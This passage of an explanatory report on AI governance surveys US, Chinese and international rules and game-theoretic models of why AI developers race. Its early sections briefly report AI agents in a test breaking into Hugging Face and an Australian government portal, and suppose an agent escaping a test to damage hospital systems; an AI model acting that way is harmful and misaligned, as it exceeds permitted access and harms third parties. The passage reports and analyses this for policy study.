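It may not pass at all. Democrats won control of both houses in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans there. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and has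 encouraged companies to police themselves, though his administration's voluntary accord does set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill, might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

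### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, have been in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public there. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The rules also forbid content that threatens state power.

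A Chinese developer can face strict rules on what its chatbot may say, but those rules don't cover a much stronger model that it uses only for research. Beijing could probably impose a slowdown on Chinese companies faster than Washington could on American ones. But foreign governments would struggle to confirm the slowdown, because China will not accept checks that require outsiders to see confidential model weights and training processes, according to Chatham House.

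### Summits and institutes

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and India. The Bletchley Declaration recognised particular dangers from frontier AI, including misuse and loss of control. Later meetings turned towards sovereignty, investment and the spread of AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The name changed from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Impact Summit in 2026. The commitments that companies made in Seoul remain the most specific promises from these meetings.

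The series also led to the International AI Safety Report, which gives governments a common account of the evidence. China and the European Union nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, but the published list does not include the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps so many governments to take part. The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel and regular dialogue.

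Several governments also have institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network to compare their methods. The network includes the United States but not China. Its members can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, but the network can't order a company to do anything. National regulators often have to rely on developers' own reports or voluntary access.

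The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the institutes to write common guidelines on automated AI research and to build the technical capacity to verify agreements. This joint work would provide some of the staff and methods that a future treaty would need. The think tank also recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year.

### Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or names the officials who would answer a call.

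A hotline between the US and China could be useful even if their AI safety talks produce no agreement. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the hack was an accident or an American attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche makes this case for a hotline, since neither government has a clear way to reassure the other.

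Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. They also have not said which operations count as major, or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

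Trump and Xi may discuss AI again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a grand bargain or arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Why the rules diverge

Governments rank the risks differently. At the September summit, Trump stressed keeping America's lead, while Xi said AI must stay "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Public speeches are weak evidence of private priorities, and China is also trying to build stronger AI. But if one government mainly fears losing the race and the other losing control, they will disagree about what they would lose by slowing down. Chatham House finds that smaller countries often care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it.

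Elections can reverse a policy before it becomes law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, just over two weeks after the Democrats' victory, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would override state laws only where they were weaker than the federal rules. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original, had not agreed to the changes. The election was probably not the only cause, since alarm about AI had been growing for months. The new version is stronger partly because it no longer depends on agreement between the parties, but that also gives a later majority more reason to undo it.

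Companies also lobby for rules they find acceptable. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the journalist Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. This came about a month after Amodei's call for limits on speed and six weeks before he proposed letting the government block models. The bill was a discussion draft and Hashim is a critic of it, so this does not prove that Anthropic wanted the weakest law available. But a company can sincerely want a common rule and still prefer one that demands little of it. If each company lobbies for the version that suits it, lawmakers in different places may end up with incompatible rules.

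Deadlines also slip for more innocent reasons. The EU delayed its high-risk duties because the technical standards and support that companies needed were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Enforcing the original date would have punished companies for failing to meet requirements that had not been fully explained. But the delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months, and some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to go from automated coding to expert level in less time than that. A delay that is harmless for hiring software could make a rule on frontier AI take effect too late to matter.

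A rule meant to protect one country can become a grievance for another. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American restrictions on chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days later, the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. That may be true of a principle both sides find easy to accept, but inspectors would need access to the data centres and chips the two countries are fighting over.

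### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House argues that lasting international rules on AI may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing does governments more political harm than coordinating. It gives four reasons. First, the United States sees no advantage in binding itself by treaty when it can regulate its companies at home, and China rejects intrusive checks. Second, international bodies can't force powerful states to comply, and those that work by consensus tend to settle for what the least willing member will accept. Third, companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, while industry estimates put global capital spending by the largest data centre operators at $527 billion for 2026. Fourth, governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, so they can't agree whether a danger is real or whether somebody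 has broken a rule.

The argument explains well why there is no treaty, but it is less convincing about what governments can do without one. Chatham House says US–China competition has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill, yet in September the two countries agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. No catastrophe had forced them to, though the summer's break-ins may have helped. The agreement is small, however, and binding limits may still require a much more serious incident.

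Waiting for a crisis is a poor strategy because the first serious one might be irreversible. Frightened governments might also adopt bad policies. The Institute for Progress worries about hasty measures such as broad bans on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also take away computing power that could help make AI safer. An incident could also set governments against each other if they disagreed about who was responsible.

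Nuclear safety shows why preparation matters even if Chatham House is right. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and that September governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. The accident clearly supplied the motive, but governments could draft the convention in five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957, with staff and a place to meet. Mengesha argues that AI governance can't count on decades of learning from accidents in this way, because the possible harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking. Governments would need to set up the meeting places and procedures before a crisis.

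### Starting with smaller agreements

Instead of a single treaty, governments could sign overlapping agreements, each covering one problem and including only the countries willing to join. Neighbouring countries might share incident reports, countries with testing institutes might accept one another's results, and the United States and China might cooperate only on accidents that could be mistaken for attacks. None of these agreements would need every government's consent, and the others could continue if one failed.

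Small international agreements can grow into larger ones. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only partial cuts in the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments later tightened it into a phase-out, and every country eventually joined. Something similar, on a much smaller scale, may have begun between the United States and China. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the 2026 understanding extends the idea to major military operations. But the 2026 understanding is less formal, since the 2024 affirmation at least appeared in official statements.

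Other fields offer models for handling AI incidents. The nuclear agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so officials don't have to argue over terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations set time limits for reporting disease outbreaks. Mengesha proposes adapting measures like these to AI, but warns that AI incidents are harder to categorize. For example, an agent that escapes a test and then damages a hospital's computers is both a laboratory accident and a cyberattack. Even so, a short agreed list of incidents that each side must report within a day would be much better than a channel with no agreed rules.

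Alliances might also rest on shared interests when countries don't share values. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition built around supply chains and economic advantage, and cites Anton Leicht's view that such groups may eventually be stronger than those based on shared principles. A coalition that controls something its members need can offer benefits for joining and withdraw them after a breach, which a summit declaration can't do.

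Sceptics can reply that governments will sign easy agreements and avoid the hard one. Countries could exchange incident reports for years while their developers kept racing, and voters might mistake the activity for protection. The ozone comparison also has limits, because chemical companies could develop substitutes at a bearable cost, while nobody has a substitute for the advantage that stronger AI might bring. The first cuts also took years to become a phase-out, so the case for starting small is much stronger if AI progress remains gradual. In a takeoff of a year or two, small agreements would need procedures for tightening them quickly, without new treaty talks.

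### Healthy variety and fragmentation

Different rules are not a problem in themselves. California can try an audit system before Congress adopts one, and Europe can discover that a deadline was unrealistic before others copy it. Laws that differ in detail can also push companies in the same direction. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even as politicians diverge in other ways.

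A useful test of whether differences between rules matter for an agreement is whether a developer can obey them all by following the strictest. Suppose California requires an incident report within two days and a federal law allows fifteen. A company that reports within two days satisfies both. But suppose China will admit foreign inspectors only if they may also examine American models, while American security law forbids showing those models to foreigners. Companies could not satisfy both governments, however careful they were.

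Rules can also be consistent across countries and still leave a gap. If every country tests models before public release but ignores their use inside the laboratory, developers can comply everywhere and still race on automated AI research. The present situation is close to this. California's proposed cap and the SAFE AI Act would begin to fill the gap in the United States, but other countries would still need matching limits.

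Governments also need to be able to compare their findings. If British and American evaluators both test a model for the ability to hack a power station, each should be able to repeat the other's work and explain any difference in results, even if their tests aren't identical. If they can't, a warning from one government looks to its rival like a negotiating tactic, and both governments have a reason to ignore it.

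## Why each company gains by breaking a shared limit

Even if Congress passed a limit and every government read the evidence the same way, each company would still have to decide whether to comply. Economists who have modelled this choice find that a company often gains by breaking the limit. It keeps the profit from reaching powerful AI sooner, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. Nobody can yet measure how strong this temptation is in practice, but the models help show what it depends on, such as the number of competitors, the reward for arriving first and the time it takes to detect cheating.

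### A race with a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety level, wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", *e*, which runs from 0 if they don't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

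Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and now runs an extra risk when it does. That costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

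s = μ/(en)

If μ and the enmity *e* are both 1, each team in a two-team race chooses a safety level of one half, and each team in a five-team race chooses one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team race lowers that chance to zero.

Knowing more about a rival can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams in this example learn each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival can't take many precautions without losing its lead. However, the model has two limitations that matter in a slow takeoff. The teams choose only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats, and the model doesn't include time.

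### Compute, danger and the prize

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies each divide their compute between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and each company chooses a fixed share for capability research. When the companies race, they each choose 50% and finish in 18 months.

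A company has to cut its research a lot to slow down much. Compute doubles every six months regardless, so a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each stage. Research also has diminishing returns, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. A company that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% finishes in 22.1 months, about four months later than it would have at 50%.

The danger at any moment is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, would occur:

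λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here *F* is how capable the AI is and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h* is the danger of having such an AI in use, and *k* is the danger of moving on to a stronger one that nobody yet understands. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, since e^(−1.03) is 0.36. Delay is valuable because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. If it did not, going slower would only expose everyone to the existing AI for longer.

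*H* is the total of λ over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In a full-speed race, *H* is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Three quarters of *H* accumulates in the last three months, when AI improves fastest.

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys them all. If they avoid one, they compete for a prize, commercial leadership, and each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 7.5% a month, a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. Gan assumes the prize is worth three times the business that each company keeps whether it wins or loses, so with three companies the prize is half of everything at stake. This fraction is written π.

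### When a company accepts another month

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*. Whether a company accepts the extra delay depends on one benefit and two drawbacks.

- The benefit is *V*/*N*, where *N* is the number of companies, because the delay affects only this company's own part of the danger.
- Profit arrives a month later, which costs *r*, the company's monthly discount rate.
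- The company also falls behind in the contest. Its chance of winning drops by κ × (1/*N*) × (*N* − 1)/*N*. Multiplying that by the value of the prize, and dividing by what the company expects to earn in total, gives a cost of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

It accepts the delay if the benefit at least matches the costs. Multiplying everything by *N* gives the condition for a racing company:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

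Under a common rule, all the companies wait together. Nobody falls behind, and the delay reduces the whole industry's danger, so the condition is much easier to meet:

V ≥ r

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month. For three companies, the racing condition is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. The companies would jointly accept a month of delay that reduced *H* by 0.0025, but a company acting alone would accept it only if the reduction were 33 times as large.

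The same calculation shows why a voluntary limit would not last. Suppose the three companies agree to the pace that is best for them jointly, which means slowing until *V* has fallen to 0.25%. One of them considers secretly finishing a month early. It estimates that the extra danger would reduce its expected earnings by a third of 0.25%, or about 0.08%. Getting its profit sooner would add 0.25%, and its better odds of winning the prize would add another 2.5%. Its rivals can make the same calculation. All three would be better off if everyone kept the limit, but each gains by breaking it, much as in a prisoner's dilemma.

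### Two, three or four companies

Adding companies lowers π, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the total at stake. With two companies, π is 3/5 and the condition becomes 2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.6, or 5.0%. With four, π is 3/7 and the condition becomes 4 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 3 × 0.43, or about 10.6%. The result is higher with four companies because having more rivals to take the prize from outweighs the fall in π.

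| | π | Least *V* at which a company waits | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 0.60 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing companies | 0.43 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.50 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

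The four companies put 95% of their compute into racing, which is all that remains after safety research, and they would put in more if they could. This leaves no compute for customers, which is hardly realistic because customers pay for the chips.

These results assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same regardless of the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the conditions for two, three and four companies are 7.5%, 8.3% and 8.0%. Companies then don't necessarily race harder when a fourth joins. The overall risk still rises as the number of companies grows from one to five, because more of them are building dangerous systems.

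In Gan's main case, merging two of the three companies would cut the risk from 75% to 53%. A common rule would cut it much further without reducing the number of companies.

### What a common rule would achieve

Even a research share of 0.06% can leave a company with a lot of compute for research. If its total compute doubles every six months for 69 months, it grows almost 3,000-fold, and by then 0.06% is more than the company's entire compute at the start. The assumption of steady doubling is a weak point in the calculation, because investors might not keep paying for chips at that rate through nearly six years of deliberately slow progress.

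A milder rule gives a more believable comparison. If the companies could delay completion by at most 12 months, the best common rule in the model would use 7.7% of compute for research and reduce the risk of catastrophe substantially, to 47%. An extra year is the least that Amodei hoped for in September.

Gan also estimates how much of the race comes from the prize. If arriving early did not help a company win it, the companies would devote 0.33% of compute to research, and the risk would be 12%. If the prize still rewarded speed but each company counted all the danger its own research created, they would devote 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. They devote 50% only when they compete for the prize and also leave some of that danger uncounted. Averaged over the two orders in which these causes could be removed, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between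 racing and a common rule.

Unilateral restraint lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. If one company cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. They slow because each now has only one serious competitor and so gains less from speed. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. If the company cuts only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

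The 27% overstates what a careful company can do today, because it requires cutting research roughly 800-fold for the whole takeoff. Anthropic, by comparison, postponed one training run by at least six weeks and continued its smaller experiments. A small slowdown by one company would also lead the others to speed up slightly if the prize were worth less than three times a company's ordinary business.

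### The White House Accord in the model

Gan predicts that the Accord, which requires safety controls and audits, will not slow the race. Each company can still choose its own research share, and a month's lead is worth as much to it as before. Even a voluntary promise about speed would fail, because each company would profit by breaking it.

Audits could still make the race safer. If they led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, since each step would seem less dangerous. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4%.

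If audits make safety research 25% more productive, the companies in the model also respond by racing faster. The risk then falls only to 66%, instead of the 63% it would reach if nobody changed speed.

The prediction follows almost directly from the assumptions, because Gan assumes that audits do not affect the reward for speed. In practice, an auditor might discover that a model was unsafe and persuade the company's directors to delay it. Audits could also help enforce a later limit. Gan does not try to measure how well the Accord's monitoring and oversight would work, so the result is best read as a warning that safety checks alone do not remove the incentive to race.

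### If every company published its findings

In theory, open publication would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every company immediately published each discovery about making AI more capable, no company could get ahead, so research would no longer improve a company's odds of winning the prize. A company's research would also speed up every competitor, and the company would share in all the danger this created. The condition for accepting a month of delay would then be *V* ≥ *r*, as under a common rule.

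In practice, companies publish their discoveries after a delay, which restores some of their head start, and they keep some research private. Publishing everything is also a shared rule that a company could profit by breaking, because it would regain its lead by secretly keeping a discovery. Gan's model leaves out foreign developers, who could read the published findings too. It also treats the danger as AI pursuing unintended goals, so it does not count what criminals might do with the same discoveries.

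### Would a slower takeoff weaken the race?

The main results assume that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. Gan also tries 36 months, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters would consider slow. The two ways to do this give different impressions.

Gan can refit the pull of the prize so that racing companies again spend half their compute on research. The race then looks as intense as before only because Gan set it that way. With this refit, κ rises from 7.5% to 9.6% a month, and a common rule would stretch the takeoff to 84 months and cut the risk from 75% to 4%.

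Keeping κ at 7.5% is more informative, since slower development doesn't obviously make customers care more about who comes first. The companies then put 33% of their compute into research and finish in 39 months, with a 66% risk of catastrophe. In this version, gradual progress does weaken the race, but it adds only about three months to the time the companies would take at full speed, while a common rule would add four years.

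This may understate the benefit of a slow takeoff, because Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75% for both lengths, and another 18 months of safety work would probably lower that risk. Faster takeoffs make the companies race harder. With κ held at 7.5%, they put everything they can into research when a full-speed takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months.

### How far to trust the numbers

The risk figures are judgements that Gan took from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the group called tentative. The example puts the risk at 75% for an 18-month takeoff, and at 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's danger and the government capped it. Gan used the 40% figure to work out how quickly safety research makes AI safer, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect as the cap. Nobody has measured that rate, and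 the value of delay depends on it. If safety research were a quarter less productive, the companies would race at the maximum and the risk would reach 89%.

Gan also set the strength of the contest, κ, by assumption, choosing the value at which racing companies devote half their compute to capability research. The 8.3% therefore describes how strong the incentives would have to be to explain such a race, but it can't show that real companies face incentives that strong. The assumed racing speed fixes only the product of κ and the size of the prize, π, so Gan had to choose π separately. If the prize were a quarter of the total at stake and κ stayed the same, the companies would put only 8% of their compute into capability research and the risk would be 49%.

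For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share stable. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this part of the takeoff start at nine months, so the shortest of them falls in this range.

The results also change a good deal if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed, the figure the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A racing company then wants a month of delay to cut the risk by 1.7%, about seven times what a common rule would require. The rule cuts the risk from 25% to 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize accounts for less than half of the difference, on average.

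If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the companies would spend more than half their compute on research even with no reward for beating a rival, because they discount the future and don't count some of the danger. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though for different questions and periods. A company that believes such figures might hurry without any competitive pressure, and could sincerely think a strict common rule is a mistake.

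Despite all this, the racing condition is always stricter than the common one when more than one company shares the danger and there is a reward for arriving early. The size of the difference is much less certain.

### Fragmentation and races nobody wants to win

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a race with more companies is more dangerous, but for a different reason. Its companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own compute, and the share devoted to safety never changes. The agreement between two such different models gives some reassurance that the conclusion is right.

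They also find that above a critical number of companies, firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In an invented example, a company would lose 150 in a catastrophe, and its rivals have already made the chance of one 50%. If the company stays out, its expected loss is 75. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 52%, for an expected loss of 78, but it also gets a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 100. That reduces its expected loss to 68, so it joins, even though it would much rather there were no race.

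This helps explain why company leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. It also gives them a selfish reason to want regulation, because a rule that applies to every company lets each one spend more on safety without falling behind competitors.

The number of companies affects which policies help. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they have enough for both speed and safety. Above the critical number of companies, the extra resources increase the danger. A limit on compute could therefore help when there are many companies but do harm when there are few. Another proposal is a cautious public project, which might lead private companies to slow down.

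They are more hopeful than Gan about one company setting an example. They expect competitors to slow down too if that company can credibly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety. In Gan's model, competitors barely respond unless the restraint is extreme. The difference matters for Anthropic's strategy, but neither model includes data on how real competitors react.

The effect of extra competitors is also less settled than these two models suggest. In earlier work, Polborn (2025) found that additional players make a race less reckless. In that model, the essential danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless one determines which levels of activity can last.

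### When restraint can sustain itself

Companies in Gan's model can't threaten to speed up if a rival cheats, because they fix their research shares in advance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety research and institutions improve at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while they can handle the best AI. Once they can't, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing here means advancing at speed *g*, as fast as safety allows.

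A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable, and racing regardless of what the other does is not.

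Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and disaster strikes at a constant rate of 0.3 whenever AI is ahead of safety. If *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the companies race. If *g* is 0.8, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, and either racing or pacing is possible. If *g* is 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing can hold but all-out racing can't. Faster safety progress helps because it reduces the growth a company gives up by pacing.

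The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Both companies may prefer pacing, but one that slows down while its rival keeps racing only loses its lead. They can maintain a limit if each paces for as long as the other does and threatens to race forever after any breach. The threat works because once one company breaches the limit, racing is the other's best response.

Restraint has to start early enough. If AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the companies prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much profit and expose them to too much danger in the meantime. This is a reason to agree on a limit before AI gets that far ahead, even if the limit does little at first.

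Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation. If *g* is 0.5 and a company can use a new model internally for six months before its rival learns of it, racing in secret gives the company a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before the rival can respond. When the danger is moderate, a delay this long can make pacing impossible even if a shorter one would not. Pacing can survive any delay if the danger is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by revealing internal progress sooner. Each company would then benefit from the evaluators' reports on its rivals, as well as from their finding safety problems in its own models.

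Openness about capabilities is most useful when companies have already agreed on a limit and can respond to a breach. Without an agreement, news that a competitor is close behind may make everyone hurry. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger. In the race they model, a team that learns of a close rival can only cut its own precautions, because it has no way to punish cheating later or reward restraint.

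Even companies that can see what their rivals do may keep racing if they don't trust each other to act sensibly. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought it would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation, assuming that stopping is permanent. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, a company that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and racing until disaster can become a stable outcome. With quicker but still imperfect monitoring, both eventually stop, though each would rather stop second. If a company strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger, both race until disaster.

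When rival companies trust each other only moderately, somewhat better monitoring can make each less willing to stop first. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to find out. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that two countries can sustain a pause if enough monitoring to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, so cheaper inspections can make an agreement possible but do not guarantee one.

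## Companies and countries outside the agreement

A company or country outside an agreement can keep racing openly while benefiting from the members' caution. Economists who study environmental treaties have found that this kind of free-riding can leave an agreement stable but with far too few members. In AI, outsiders can also use what the members have already built to catch up with them.

### Why four actors agree and a fifth stays out

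Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In a simple version of the problem, ten identical actors, which could be countries or companies, can each provide one unit of restraint. Every actor gains 1 from each unit, but the actor that provides it also loses 3.5. Providing a unit alone would leave an actor 2.5 worse off, so without an agreement nobody shows any restraint.

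Members of an agreement decide together and count the benefit to every member. If a unit costs 3.5, three members do nothing because it is worth only 3 to the group, but four members all go ahead because it is worth 4.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

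The four members stay in the agreement because it needs all of them. If one leaves, the other three no longer gain from restraint and abandon it, so the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. A fifth actor has no such reason to join, because it gets 4 by staying outside and would get 1.5 by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, calls an agreement internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining.

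Everyone would do far better if all ten actors signed. Each would get 6.5, and the total would be two and a half times what the agreement of four achieves. But any one of them could then get 9 by leaving.

The result gets worse as the number of actors grows. With a hundred actors, each giving up as much for restraint as before, the stable agreement still has four members and achieves only 4% of what full participation would. Barrett likewise found that treaties of this kind can do little when many countries share the resource. The agreement is larger when restraint requires giving up more. If each of ten actors must give up 8.5, the stable agreement has nine members, but even full participation would gain the ten only 15 in total.

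*Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that the basic model allows at most three signatories, and that adding trade can make the stable group considerably larger, but without the deeper emissions cuts one would hope for. Real treaties are often much larger than three countries. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, gives an average of 25 countries for international environmental agreements. However, the members of a large treaty may still commit to little. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, 35 countries promised to cut their emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels.

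### Where the example fits AI badly

Unlike the ten actors in the example, AI developers are not equal. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A treaty between those two countries would leave out nearly every government but cover about four fifths of that compute. This makes a small agreement more useful than the example suggests, but no easier to reach. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled countries that differ in how much pollution harms them, and found that the difference did not enlarge the stable coalition. The United States and China similarly differ in how much they fear losing control of AI.

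The example also assumes that each unit of restraint helps by the same amount. If a single reckless developer could cause a global catastrophe, restraint by nine actors out of ten might achieve almost nothing. In the extreme case, where restraint is worthless unless all ten exercise it, a member saves 3.5 by leaving but loses 10. Full agreement and no agreement are then both stable, as in a stag hunt.

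Outsiders in the example gain only from the reduced danger. The temptation to stay out of an AI agreement is stronger, because a developer could also take its rivals' customers and a country might gain a military advantage. In Gan's model, for example, two companies keep racing when a third holds back.

The most hopeful difference is that members can penalise outsiders. An actor that joins an agreement that is already working ends up 2.5 worse off, because it loses 3.5 by restraining itself and gains back 1. If members could impose a penalty of more than 2.5 on everyone outside, every actor would do better to join, and the agreement would grow to include all ten. The Montreal Protocol on ozone used this method, and *Earth stewardship* reports that it succeeded partly because it threatened countries outside the treaty with trade restrictions. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate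 club on the same principle, with trade benefits for members only.

A penalty has to be worth imposing for the members. If they stop selling chips to an outsider, they lose those sales, and an outsider that expects them to give in after a year may wait until they do.

### How outsiders catch up

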